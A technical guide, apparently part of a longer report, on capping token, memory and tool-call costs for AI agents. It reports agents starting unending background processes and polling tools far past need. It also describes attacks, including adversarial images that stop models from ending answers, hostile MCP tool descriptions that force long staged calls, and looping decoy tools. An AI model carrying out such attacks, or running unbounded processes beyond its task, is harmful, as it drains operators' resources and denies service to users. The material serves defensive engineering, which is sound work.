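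Commercial providers have their own size limits and formulas for converting images to tokens, which can differ between models from the same company. Many also shrink large images automatically, so the number of tokens per image stops rising at a certain size. An operator can find that size by sending the same screenshot at several resolutions and noting where the input token count reported by the provider stops rising. The test is worth repeating after a change of model.

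Automatic resizing only limits the tokens per image. It doesn't limit the number of images, and the agent's machine may still have to decode and upload the original. Resizing can also make a screenshot useless. If a service reduces the longest side to 2,000 pixels, the 100,000-pixel capture in the table shrinks to a strip 38 pixels wide with no legible text. The bill stays small, but the agent can't do its task and may keep replanning.

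### What old screenshots cost

Suppose an agent takes one 3,000-token screenshot per step for 30 steps. If the program keeps them all, the first call contains one screenshot and the last contains 30, which makes 465 in total, or 1.395 million visual tokens. If each call contains only the three most recent screenshots, including the current one, the total is 87 screenshots or 261,000 tokens. More generally, when each call contains the last k screenshots of v tokens, a run of N steps (with N at least k) sends

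$$v\left(kN-\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\right)$$

visual tokens. For a fixed k, this grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square.

Prompt caching complicates the comparison, since dropping an old screenshot breaks the cache from that point on. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Where and How to Prune*, analysed this problem for agents that run on their own hardware. Once the window of old screenshots starts to slide, only the text before the first screenshot remains safe to reuse. When they forced the model to reuse cached computation for the later parts, its success rate on AITW, a set of recorded tasks on Android phones, fell from 0.7035 to 0.5433.

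At the rates Anthropic charged for its five-minute cache in June 2026, keeping every screenshot can be slightly cheaper than keeping three. The program can also drop screenshots in batches. In the last row of this table, it lets 12 accumulate, then keeps only the newest three, including the current one.

| What the program keeps | Visual tokens sent in 30 steps | Cost, as tokens at the normal price | Most screenshots in one call |
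|---|---|---|---|
| Every screenshot, with caching | 1,395,000 | 243,000 | 30 |
| The last three, without caching | 261,000 | 261,000 | 3 |
| Up to 12, then the newest three, with caching | 615,000 | 179,000 | 12 |

Dropping screenshots in batches is cheapest when the cache works. But if a slow page makes the cache expire before every step, all 615,000 tokens in the batch method are billed at the write price, which is equivalent to 769,000 tokens at the normal price. Keeping every screenshot then costs the equivalent of 1.74 million. Keeping only the last three has the lowest worst-case cost, so it is the safer choice for an agent that reads hostile pages. It also leaves the most room in the context window for text.

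A company that runs its own model can avoid some repeated work without dropping any screenshots. The vision encoder processes each screenshot separately, so its output for a given image is the same at every step. Li, Pan and colleagues stored this output and reused it while the screenshot stayed in the history. This cut encoding time per step by 67% and total running time by 12%, but raised peak GPU memory by 1.5%. The success rate barely changed, from 0.7035 to 0.7030. The LLM still has to process all the visual tokens, so this doesn't replace a limit on old screenshots.

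### Images that exhaust memory or crash the server

The memory a decoded image needs is its width times its height times the number of bytes per pixel. The common RGBA format uses four bytes per pixel, one each for red, green, blue and transparency. A 20,000×20,000 image in this format needs 1.6 GB, whatever its file size. If 16 agents on one machine open such a file at the same time, they need 25.6 GB for the pixels alone, and resizing may require a second copy.

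A program that decodes a large image to shrink it uses the memory for the full-size image first. It should instead check the dimensions before decoding and reject the file if they are too large. Common formats store the dimensions separately from the compressed pixels, so the program can read them without decoding the image. Some image libraries refuse extremely large images by default, but their limits may still be far higher than an agent needs.

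If an agent captures whole web pages, an attacker can make its screenshots large without uploading a file. A page's author decides how tall it is, and a page that loads more content as the browser scrolls may have no fixed end. The operator can set the size of a screenshot by capturing only the viewport, the part of the page visible in the browser window.

Animations, videos and documents with many pages can also use up memory, since each frame can be small while the total is very large. A thousand frames of 1920×1080 pixels take about 6.2 GB even at three bytes per pixel. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, had a vulnerability (CVE-2026-34755) because it didn't limit the number of frames in a request, so one request could exhaust the server's memory.

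Even a very small image can crash a server, as a single-pixel image could through another vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22773. Code that divides images into patches may not handle one smaller than a patch, so the program should also set a minimum width and height. It should cap the length of each side as well as the total number of pixels, because an image one pixel high and a million pixels wide has fewer pixels than an ordinary screenshot.

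Operators who run vLLM should check whether their version has either flaw, because a crash ends every run on the server. They should keep the size checks after updating, since these also protect other software that handles the image before it reaches the model.

### Images that make the model write too much

An LLM writes one token at a time and stops when it produces a special end token or reaches the output limit. Researchers have altered images so that the model delays the end token, often by repeating itself.

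*Verbose Images* (2024) introduced this kind of attack on large vision-language models. The attacker changes an image in ways that are hard to see and that lower the probability of the end token. Calculating these changes requires white-box access (full access to the model's internal values).

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, also used white-box access. They found that a model is much more likely to stop after some kinds of word or symbol, such as punctuation, than after others. Their attack therefore suppresses the end token more strongly at those points. It also reduces the variety in the model's internal states, which makes repetition more likely. The attack changes each colour value in the image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

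Luo and colleagues needed access to the vision encoder and the part that connects it to the LLM, but not to the LLM's parameters. They trained a small language model to find text that makes the target write at length, then altered an image until its encoded form resembled that text.

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for inside access to the model. The attack sends images to the model and measures only the length of its answers. It tries small patches with different patterns and positions, keeps those that lead to the longest answers, and combines and varies them. A second stage makes the patches less visible while keeping the answers long.

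The following results all come from experiments on ordinary MS-COCO photographs with an output limit of 1,024 tokens. The normal lengths for *ChronoPatch* are calculated from the percentage increases that Xing and colleagues report.

| Attack | Access | Model | Normal output | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verbose Images*, as tested by Luo and colleagues | Full | Qwen2-VL-2B | 158 | 809 |
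| *LingoLoop* | Full | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 1,020 |
| *LingoLoop* | Full | InternVL3-8B | 76 | 554 |
| Luo and colleagues | Vision encoder and connecting part | Qwen2-VL-2B | 158 | 1,024 |
| *ChronoPatch* | Answers only | Qwen3-VL-8B | About 400 | 938 |
| *ChronoPatch* | Answers only | InternVL3-8B | About 240 | 1,022 |

The models, instructions and amount of preparation differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. For example, *Verbose Images* produced an average of 332 tokens on InstructBLIP in tests by Fu and colleagues, but 1,004 in tests by Luo and colleagues. Fu's group refined each image for 300 rounds and Luo's for 5,000, which may explain much of the gap.

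*ChronoPatch* also affected commercial services, though less strongly. With at most 500 queries per service, Xing and colleagues lengthened answers by 81.5% on ChatGPT-5, 42.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 37.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers took 1.8 to 2.3 times as long as normal to arrive. Sonnet had the smallest increase in length but the largest in delay, so something besides output length, such as server load, may have contributed to the delays.

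Larger models seem to take more effort to attack. Within 500 queries, *ChronoPatch* drove the output to its limit for 92% of images on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, but only 36% on the 32-billion-parameter version. An attacker who finds a working image may be able to reuse it against the same model with the same settings, so the number of queries needed to find one isn't a lasting protection.

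None of these experiments attacked an agent. Fu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues had models describe photographs, and Xing and colleagues also used collections of photographs. An agent gets longer instructions and has to choose an action, and the screenshot changes from step to step. The attacker usually controls only part of the screen, and the browser may scale or compress that part. These differences probably make the attack harder. But *ChronoPatch* covers no more than 5% of the image in its main tests, and a 300×250 advertisement takes up 3.6% of a 1920×1080 screen. One 2026 attack mentioned by Xing and colleagues comes closer to an agent. It targets robots controlled by vision-language models, and text in the robot's surroundings triggers excessive reasoning.

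These attacks change an image's content but not its size. They don't show how an oversized screenshot would affect a complete agent, so the token and memory figures above are calculations, not attack results.

Defences that discourage repetition help only partly. Many models have a repetition penalty, a setting that makes words less likely once they have appeared. *LingoLoop* still reached the 1,024-token limit at every penalty Fu and colleagues tried, up to 1.15. When they instead banned every repeated pair of tokens, the attack still reached the limit, and answers to unaltered images grew from 68 to 207 tokens, probably because the model had to look for new wording. Xing and colleagues used a penalty of 1.2, which shortened the output under attack by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. But it also changed 94 of 100 answers to normal images on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3.

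Altering the image before the model reads it is another partial defence. Compression, blurring, random resizing and reduced visual detail each weakened *ChronoPatch* on Qwen3-VL, but answers were still 45% to 68% longer than normal. Downscaling screenshots may therefore disrupt some images altered by an attacker, but it isn't a reliable defence.

A fixed output limit works regardless of how the image causes the problem. When Fu and colleagues varied the limit on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attack on MS-COCO images used all of it each time:

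| Output limit | Output under attack | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 256 tokens | 10.2 s |
| 512 tokens | 512 tokens | 17.8 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 32.4 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 69.5 s |

Without an attack, the average answer was 68 tokens long and took 2.6 seconds. The damage therefore depends mostly on the operator's limit on answer length. If that limit were 32,000 tokens, an answer that reached it at step 2 of a 30-step run would be sent back to the model 28 times, adding 896,000 input tokens.

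### Limits to apply, in order

The program should check images in the following order, so that it doesn't use memory or tokens on an image it will later reject. The checks should run outside the model and cover images from tools and attachments as well as the agent's own screenshots.

1. Read the width, height and number of frames before decoding. If the program can't determine them cheaply, it should reject the file.
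2. Apply minimum and maximum values for each side, a cap on total pixels and a cap on frames. The pixel cap should apply to all frames together, and the operator should multiply the memory it allows by the number of runs that share the machine.
3. Capture only the viewport or a bounded region. If the agent asks for a single element of the page, the program should cut the capture off at a fixed size, because a hostile page can make one element as tall as it likes.
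4. Downscale the image to a fixed maximum and record the scale, so that the program can convert the model's clicks back to screen coordinates.
5. Keep a small, fixed number of old screenshots. The program can replace the others with a line of text that records the action and its result.
6. Set an output limit for each model call. If the answer reaches the limit before it contains a complete action, the program should discard it and count the step as failed.

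An operator can base the pixel cap on the largest screen its agents use. For example, a cap of 10 million pixels admits a 3840×2160 desktop and limits each decoded image to 40 MB. This cap may cause a false stop when a person uploads a detailed map or scan. In that case, the program can ask for a smaller file or process the image in sections, as long as every section counts toward the run's limits.

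Downscaling makes the conversion of clicks necessary. Suppose the captured region starts at position (x₀, y₀) on the screen and measures W×H pixels, and the program shrinks it to w×h. If the model chooses the point (x, y) in the smaller image, the program has to click at

$$\left(x_0+x\frac{W}{w},\ \ y_0+y\frac{H}{h}\right).$$

If a 2560×1440 viewport is shrunk to 1280×720, the point (640, 300) in the shrunk image becomes (1280, 600) in the viewport. On high-resolution displays, the screenshot may contain two pixels per mouse unit, in which case the program must also divide by two. If a model gives positions as fractions of the image, the program must first convert them to pixels.

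An error in scaling click coordinates can cause the unnecessary replanning that the limits should prevent, even without an attacker. The agent clicks beside the button, sees no change and replans. A provider's automatic resizing can introduce this error without warning, because the model may give coordinates for the smaller image. The program can avoid this by shrinking the screenshot below the provider's resizing threshold before sending it.

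Downscaling may make small text illegible, so the program can offer a zoom action that sends one region of the screen, up to a maximum size, at full resolution. Each zoom adds an image and usually another model call, so a hostile page full of tiny text could lead the agent to zoom repeatedly. The program should also limit the number of zooms per step.

The output limit has to leave room for the action and for any reasoning that counts as output. An operator can set it somewhat above the longest answers in successful runs. When an answer reaches the limit, repeating the same call may produce the same long answer. The program could instead retry once with a screenshot of a smaller region that leaves out the suspect part of the page, and treat the step as failed if that doesn't work.

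### What smaller and fewer screenshots cost in accuracy

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from research on making agents faster, which involves no attackers but measures how a model performs when it sees less of the screen. Li, Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on AITW and gave it the current screenshot and up to four earlier ones. They measured step success, the share of steps at which the model chooses the right action. They compared removing visual tokens at random with methods such as FastV, which drops the tokens that receive the least attention inside the model.

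| What the model received | Step success on AITW |
|---|---|
| All screenshots in full | 0.7035 |
| Old screenshots without a random half of their tokens | 0.7027 |
| Old screenshots without half of their tokens, chosen by FastV | 0.6996 |
| Old screenshots at 80% of their width and height | 0.6965 |
| Old screenshots without a random 90% of their tokens | 0.6842 |
| Current screenshot without half of its tokens, chosen by FastV | 0.6612 |
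| No old screenshots | 0.6453 |
| Current screenshot without 80% of its tokens, chosen by FastV | 0.5461 |

Dropping half the tokens of the current screenshot lowered the success rate by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points when the same method dropped half the tokens of old screenshots. The agent needs the current screenshot to find the button it should press and uses the old ones mostly to keep track of what it has done.

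But removing the old screenshots lowered performance by 5.8 points, more than halving the current one did. Keeping only a tenth of their tokens recovered about two thirds of that loss, so a rough view of recent steps is worth keeping. These models had learned to use old screenshots during training, so an agent that records its progress well in text might lose less without them.

*Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with Qwen2-VL-2B. Its method keeps fewer tokens from older screenshots than from recent ones. The average success rate across AITW and GUI-Odyssey, a set of tasks that involve several phone apps, was 70.6% with full screenshots. It was 70.0% when the old screenshots kept 40% of their tokens and 66.5% when they kept 10%. Cutting tokens from the current screenshot lowered success more,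 to 68.8% when it kept 75% of its tokens and 61.6% when it kept 45%.

Shrinking screenshots by age also worked better than shrinking all old ones equally, but only by about one point. An operator that uses a commercial model can do this too, because it only requires resizing images before sending them. Removing individual visual tokens requires access to the model's internals. With prompt caching, however, the program would have to shrink old screenshots in batches, just as when it drops them.

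The two groups disagree on whether to shrink old screenshots. Li, Pan and colleagues advise against it because it lowered success on most of their tests, while storing the encoder's output did not. But the losses on Qwen3-VL-2B were mostly below one point, and their alternative doesn't reduce the number of tokens. A loss that small is probably acceptable to someone who needs to limit the cost of a run.

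A program can shrink the current screenshot somewhat if it removes only the plain parts. *AQuaUI* divides a screenshot into quarters, then divides each quarter again until every region looks nearly uniform, and keeps one token per region. A large blank area becomes a few tokens, while text and icons keep theirs. On tests where a model must find the right place to click, *AQuaUI* removed about 30% of the visual tokens. Average accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 0.5 on the 8-billion and 0.9 on the 32-billion.

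Losses on some benchmarks were larger than these averages. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests small targets in professional software, MAI-UI-8B's score fell from 64.5% to 59.1%. An operator whose agents use spreadsheets or design programs should therefore test on those programs before reducing the resolution. The 8-billion-parameter model saved only 0.09 seconds per answer and the 32-billion one only 0.23 seconds, while the smallest model became slightly slower.

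A method that adapts to the screen's content can't cap the number of tokens. An attacker can give a page a finely textured background, which leaves *AQuaUI* with few uniform regions to merge and brings the token count back toward its maximum. The operator can expect fewer tokens on ordinary pages but has to plan for the maximum. Some methods also reduce the use of one resource but increase the use of another. In the tests by Li, Pan and colleagues, FastV halved the number of tokens from old screenshots but raised peak GPU memory on AITW from 5.1 GB to 9.1 GB, because it needs attention values that faster software doesn't store. Removing tokens at random slightly reduced memory use.

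These experiments all score single steps or single clicks, mostly with small models, so they don't measure how many more tasks would fail. An agent often needs several more steps to recover from a wrong click, so blurred screenshots could reduce the tokens used per step but increase the tokens used per task. An operator can check this by running its usual tasks at two resolutions and comparing the total tokens per completed task. If the smaller size doesn't reduce that total, the operator can save more by keeping the current screenshot sharp and sending fewer old ones.

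## Limiting tool calls and tool output

Tool calls can run up a large bill even if an agent never replans and takes only small screenshots. Each call uses output tokens for its arguments, may take time and money to run, and adds its result to the context. The operator of a tool can influence how often the agent calls it and how much text each call produces.

### Four patterns of excessive tool use

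An agent can make too many tool calls in a long chain, where each result leads to another call, or in a burst, where the model requests many calls in one step and the program runs them in parallel. It may also keep retrying a call that fails, and a single call may return a huge result that stays in the context. A limit that stops one of these patterns often does not stop another.

| Pattern | Example | What grows most | A limit that misses it |
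|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | A tool reports that its work is unfinished and asks for another call | Model calls and repeated history | A cap on output per model call |
| Parallel burst | The model looks up 20 products at once | Load on the tools, then the context | A cap on steps |
| Retries | A search service times out, and both the program and the model try again | Time and calls | A retry cap in only one of the two |
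| Large result | A database query returns a whole table | Every later input | A cap on the number of calls |

A burst of tool calls in one step is easy to overlook because it doesn't increase the number of steps. In the ten-step example from earlier, each step adds 2,000 tokens and the whole run uses 140,000 input tokens. If the model makes 20 calls at step 3 instead of one, and each returns 2,000 tokens, the context grows by an extra 38,000 tokens. The program sends those extra tokens at each of the seven remaining steps, which adds 266,000 input tokens and nearly triples the total.

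*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent programs, all of which let the model decide whether to retry a failed call. The two built with the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain start parallel calls together, while the third limits how many can run on each server. Their loops end after 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 LangGraph steps, and none of these limits is measured in individual tool calls.

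### How a tool server reaches the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The program that runs the agent, called the host, connects to one or more servers and requests a list of tools from each. The list gives each tool's name, description and argument format. The host puts this list in the model's context. When the model writes a call, the host sends it to the server and adds the reply to the context.

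Text from the server therefore reaches the model first in the tool descriptions and later in the tool results. The descriptions take up space in every model call, even if the agent never uses the tools. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that the prompt grew roughly in proportion to the number of enabled tools, and mentioned that the programming agents Cursor and Cline allowed at most 40 enabled at a time.

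A host can check that a result has the format the server declared. This catches malformed data, but a correctly formatted result can still be enormous or contain instructions to call the tool again.

### A tool that withholds its answer

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment behind Promptfoo's summary of a tool attack, including its factor of 658. The attacker operates an MCP server that the user's task needs, and changes only the text that the model reads. The altered text describes a tool that works in numbered stages and requires a long piece of filler as an argument at each stage. The tool returns the real result only after the last stage, so the agent still completes the task.

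An automated search tried small changes to this text and kept the ones that made runs longer without making them fail. With Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs with a hand-written version of the text and 80.5% with the optimised version. Average output rose from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, a similar collection. The table shows the average number of output tokens per request.

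| Model | ToolBench, normal | ToolBench, attack | Factor | BFCL, normal | BFCL, attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
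| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |

The average exceeded 60,000 tokens in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Mistral Large in the case with the factor of 658, where it normally wrote only 87 tokens. Seed-32B wrote far more under attack, but its factor was 95. Depending on the model and the collection, between 76% and 96% of runs followed the long chain and gave a correct answer, so checking the final answer wouldn't reveal the attack.

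Energy use rose most for Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, about 560-fold, from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. Ordinary work on the same hardware slowed by 35% to 66%, a wider range than Promptfoo's summary suggests.

These factors count only output tokens, but the long arguments also stay in the history, where the model reads them again as input. The attack used about six tool calls. If Llama's 81,830 tokens were spread evenly over six calls and the program kept them all, the model would read the first argument six more times, the second five more times, and so on, adding about 286,000 input tokens.

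### Why a cap on each model call isn't enough

The experiment already had a limit of 16,384 output tokens per model call. Llama's average comes to about 13,600 tokens per tool call, so the attack could stay below the limit each time and continue in the next call. If a run may make N model calls of at most M output tokens each, its total output is at most

$$N \times M.$$

Reducing M helps, but an attacker can ask for shorter arguments over more stages. With M = 1,000 and N = 10, the agent can write at most 10,000 tokens per run, whatever the tool requests.

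Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of detecting the attack. One filter used a language model to measure how unusual the text was, but the attack's text scored within the range of harmless tool descriptions. They also asked the agent's model to monitor its own behaviour, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, judge the whole run. Self-monitoring and the two safety models each flagged fewer than 3% of attacked runs. A model that checks for harmful content is unlikely to flag a request to complete another stage, because such a request isn't harmful content.

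They also tried capping tokens and tool calls per session. The attack's success rate stayed high for most models because the attack adapted and used up most of the allowance. But this measure counts a run that uses its whole allowance as a success for the attacker, even if the allowance is small. The caps did limit the worst-case cost, which is what an operator needs from them.

A cap below the number of stages would end the chain before the tool returns the real result, and the user's task would fail. The operator would then need another server that does the same job. A host can also store the tool descriptions the operator approved and refuse a server that changes them. This might catch a tool that becomes hostile later, but not one that was hostile from the start or that hides its demands in its replies.

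The experiment used a simulator, placeholder tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. It also used older models, so the exact factors may not apply to current ones. For any model, total token use is still the number of calls multiplied by the average tokens per call.

### Extra tools that send the agent in circles

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 tools that do nothing useful, spread them over three servers, and added them to an agent's normal set. Some require repeated confirmations, some send the agent through stages of checking and refinement that lead back to the start, and others add unrelated subtasks. The agent calls them because their descriptions present these steps as a necessary part of careful work.

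The effects were largest in Qwen-Code, a programming agent. It had 44 normal tools and worked on seven problems that every model could solve without the attack. The table shows averages over five repetitions.

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attack | Factor | Time, normal | Time, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 176 s | 449 s |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 82 s | 2,260 s |
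| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 77 s | 727 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 222 s | 1,580 s |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 89 s | 925 s |

These figures count both input and output tokens, while Zhou's count only output. MiniMax-M2 has the highest factor, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens as MiniMax-M2, including 123 million on a single problem. The totals could get this high because the agent was allowed up to 1,000 turns per session and up to 20 consecutive tool calls per turn. Some runs used up their allowance and produced no output.

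The damage to accuracy depended on the task. In a simpler agent with 100 normal tools, most models answered science questions about as accurately as before but used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, three of the models fell below 10% accuracy. The loops either used up the run before the agent had checked its code or led the agent to change a correct solution.

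In most cases, adding the 100 normal tools to the 14 hostile ones left the factor unchanged or raised it. Lee and colleagues suggest that normal calls break up the repetition and make the loop harder to see. This is another reason to look for repeated calls over the whole run.

They tested one defence, NoWait, which prevents the model from writing words such as "wait" and "however" that often begin another round of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times as many tokens on mathematics problems. NoWait shortens the reasoning within a step, but these loops add steps. The study didn't test stricter call limits or a review of tools before they reach the agent. Offering the agent only the tools its task needs would probably remove most of this risk, since nobody needed the 14 tools. It wouldn't help against the attack by Zhou's group, where the user needs the hostile tool.

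### Tool results that the owner keeps paying for

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests six versions of an attack that works through tool results kept in the history. In the direct version, a tool returns padding and suggests another call. Other versions start with small results and increase them later, spread the loop over several tools, or adjust each result to stay below the host's estimated limit.

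The study measures them with a cost amplification factor, defined as the total input of the run divided by the input of its first call. This differs from the amplification factor used so far, which divides by the use of the same task without an attack. If the first input has P tokens and every step adds d tokens, a run of N steps scores

$$\frac{NP+dN(N-1)/2}{P}=N+\frac{d}{P}\cdot\frac{N(N-1)}{2}.$$

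The harmless ten-step run with P = 5,000 and d = 2,000 uses 140,000 input tokens, so it scores 28. A harmless run of 50 steps scores 540. A shorter first call also raises the score. With a first input of 50 tokens, the same ten steps would score 1,810.

Across 243 runs, the highest score was 14,293. The runs began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, which helps explain such a large number. The median scores of harmless runs give a better comparison:

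| Model | Harmless run | Direct attack | Attack that adapts to limits | Direct attack relative to harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 | 440 | 162 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 107 | 331 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.3 | 39.8 | 119 | 0.9 |
| Mistral-Large | 23.7 | 4,337 | 269 | 183 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55.1 | 3,600 | 1,426 | 65 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1.0 | 834 | 1,011 | 834 |

The record score of 14,293, on Mistral-Large, is about 600 times that model's median harmless run, which is still a severe attack. On Llama-3.3-70B, however, a score of about 40 means that the direct attack had no effect, because those runs ended within two turns. The harmless score of 1.0 for Qwen-3-235B means that its typical harmless run ended after one model call, so attacks on it are compared with a run in which the model never received a tool result.

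The measured costs were lower than one might expect from the scores. Among the sessions with a listed price, the median attack cost $0.72 and the most expensive cost $3.40, while the median harmless session cost $0.014. Only nine of the priced sessions were harmless, so the ratio of about 50 between the medians is only a rough estimate.

The score needs to be compared with that of a harmless run, because it can be high even when an attack hardly affects the bill. In a separate test of caching, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 short sessions on each of two services and compared the bill with the price of the first input. Caching halved the bill on Mistral, where 58% of input came from the cache, but saved only 0.9% on Groq, where 2% did. The attacks still cost 16 to 21 times the first input on Mistral and 26 to 37 times on Groq, but this was between 12% less and 31% more than harmless sessions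 cost.

### Keeping, dropping or shortening old results

The same study compared three ways of handling old results. The host can keep every result in full, replace all but the newest with a marker, or replace all but the newest with a short summary of their facts. Ordinary code generated the summaries, so they didn't require another model call.

On tasks where tools kept returning the same facts with new padding, keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives, even after cache discounts. On tasks where the agent needed earlier results, it solved 10 of 12 on one service and 11 of 12 on the other with summaries, about as many as with the full history, but only 2 of 12 on each when the host dropped those results. Dropping old results is therefore a poor default for tool output, though it works fairly well for screenshots.

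These tasks had well-defined facts that code could extract. Free text, such as a long legal document, is harder to summarise this way. The savings should grow as runs get longer.

### Checks on each tool call

The checks belong in a gateway, a component outside the agent through which every model and tool call has to pass. The operator can't rely on tool servers to limit themselves. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for MCP servers and connections and found signs of any relevant limit in only 71. For each tool call, the gateway does the following:

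1. It checks that the operator has approved the tool for this task and that the arguments are no longer than the tool needs.
2. It checks the caps for the tool and the run, counting calls by sub-agents too, and reserves tokens for the result.
3. If too many calls are already running, it puts the new one in a queue.
4. It sends the call with a timeout and stops reading the reply at a fixed size, so that an endless reply can't fill the memory.
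5. If the call fails, it retries only when the error is likely to be temporary and the retry budget allows it.
6. It stores a long result outside the context and gives the model a short extract.

If the gateway refuses a call, it sends the model a message naming the limit that applied and counts the refusal toward the caps. A long series of refused or repeated calls can also justify stopping the run.

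The values in this table are only examples. An operator should start from the number of calls and the result sizes in its own successful runs.

| Limit | Example | Legitimate work it breaks | What reduces the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per run | 30 | Research across many sources, long programming tasks | A higher cap for named types of task |
| Calls per tool | 10 | Reading records or search results page by page | A tool that returns several records per call |
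| Parallel calls | 4 | Large batches of quick lookups, which take longer | A queue, so that the extra calls wait instead of failing |
| Sub-agent depth | 1 | Tasks whose parts need dividing again | The first agent divides the task further |
| Time per call | 60 s | Software builds, large exports | A background job with its own deadline |
| Result size | 2,000 tokens | Comparing passages across a whole document | Tools that search or fetch parts of the stored result |
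| Retries per run | 3, plus 1 per 10 successful calls | Tools that fail often but recover | Longer waits between attempts |

### Caps on calls, parallel calls and sub-agents

A cap per tool stops an agent that keeps calling one server, but the agent may switch to another tool that does the same job, as one did in Li and Wang's experiment. So the gateway should count similar tools, such as all search engines, as one group. The cap on the whole run limits loops through many unrelated tools.

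A low cap on tool calls can stop legitimate work. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues tested a medium setting that allowed five consecutive tool turns, three calls per turn and 15 calls in total. It stopped all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. They then applied the limit on consecutive turns only when the context was growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But because the attacks were recorded, the attacker couldn't adapt to the new rule, and a slow chain of small results might avoid it. A fixed cap well above normal use should therefore remain as a backup.

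Higher caps also bring diminishing returns. In *LiveMCP-101* (2025), a test of agents on difficult tasks with MCP tools, even the best models gained little beyond a moderate number of tokens. This is weak evidence for any particular cap, because those models are now old and newer ones may make better use of long runs.

Limiting parallel calls mostly makes an agent slower. Twenty lookups of three seconds each take three seconds if they all run at once, 15 seconds in groups of four, and a minute one at a time, so running every call in sequence is a poor way to prevent bursts. The queue also needs a maximum length, or all the calls in a burst will still run, just later. Calls from all runs to one server need a shared limit too, since 50 runs with four parallel calls each add up to 200 calls at once.

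Sub-agents multiply quickly because each can start more. If every agent starts b others and this continues for D levels below the first, the total number of agents is

$$1+b+b^2+\dots+b^D.$$

With b = 3 and D = 3, one request leads to 40 agents. If each uses 140,000 input tokens, they use 5.6 million in total. With D = 1, there are four agents, which use 560,000. The gateway also needs to cap the total number of sub-agents, because one agent could start a hundred others directly without exceeding the depth cap. Calls by all sub-agents should count toward the first agent's call cap.

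### Timeouts and background jobs

A timeout on each call does little to limit the total time of a run. Thirty calls in sequence, each with a 60-second timeout, can take half an hour, or an hour and a half with three attempts per call. The run therefore needs its own deadline, and the gateway should shorten a call's timeout when less time than that is left in the run.

When a tool call times out, the agent stops waiting for an answer, but the tool may keep running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, found that they readily started background processes with no end condition in response to harmless requests. The operating system should enforce a time limit on every process an agent starts, even after the agent's run has ended.

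Work that takes longer than the timeout can run as a background job. The tool returns a job number at once, and the agent checks the status later. The risk is then that the agent may check too many times. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks that depended on a status that stayed pending. Three of four 2026 models went from five or six calls to about the limit of 200, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from five to 26. The gateway can avoid this by checking the status itself, without a model call, and returning to the agent only when the job finishes or its deadline passes.

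### Limits on result size

A result limit works best if the program applies it before the result enters the context. The history then never changes, so prompt caching continues to work.

Suppose a tool returns 20,000 tokens at step 2 of a 50-step run. Keeping the full result in context adds 960,000 input tokens, as calculated earlier, while keeping a 1,000-token extract adds 48,000. Each time the agent later fetches a section of the stored result, it needs an extra step, which adds about 105,000 tokens, so eight fetches use up nearly all of the saving. An agent that has to read the whole document should therefore get it all at once, or pass it to a sub-agent that reads it in a separate context and returns a short answer.

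The extract should include the full length of the result and how to fetch more, because an agent that mistakes an extract for the whole may wrongly report that a record doesn't exist. For structured data, the program can keep the column names, the first rows and the number of rows. It should never split a record, since a truncated number can look valid. Error messages also need a limit, but the end may be more useful to keep than the beginning. Stored results take up disk space, so they need a size limit and an expiry date.

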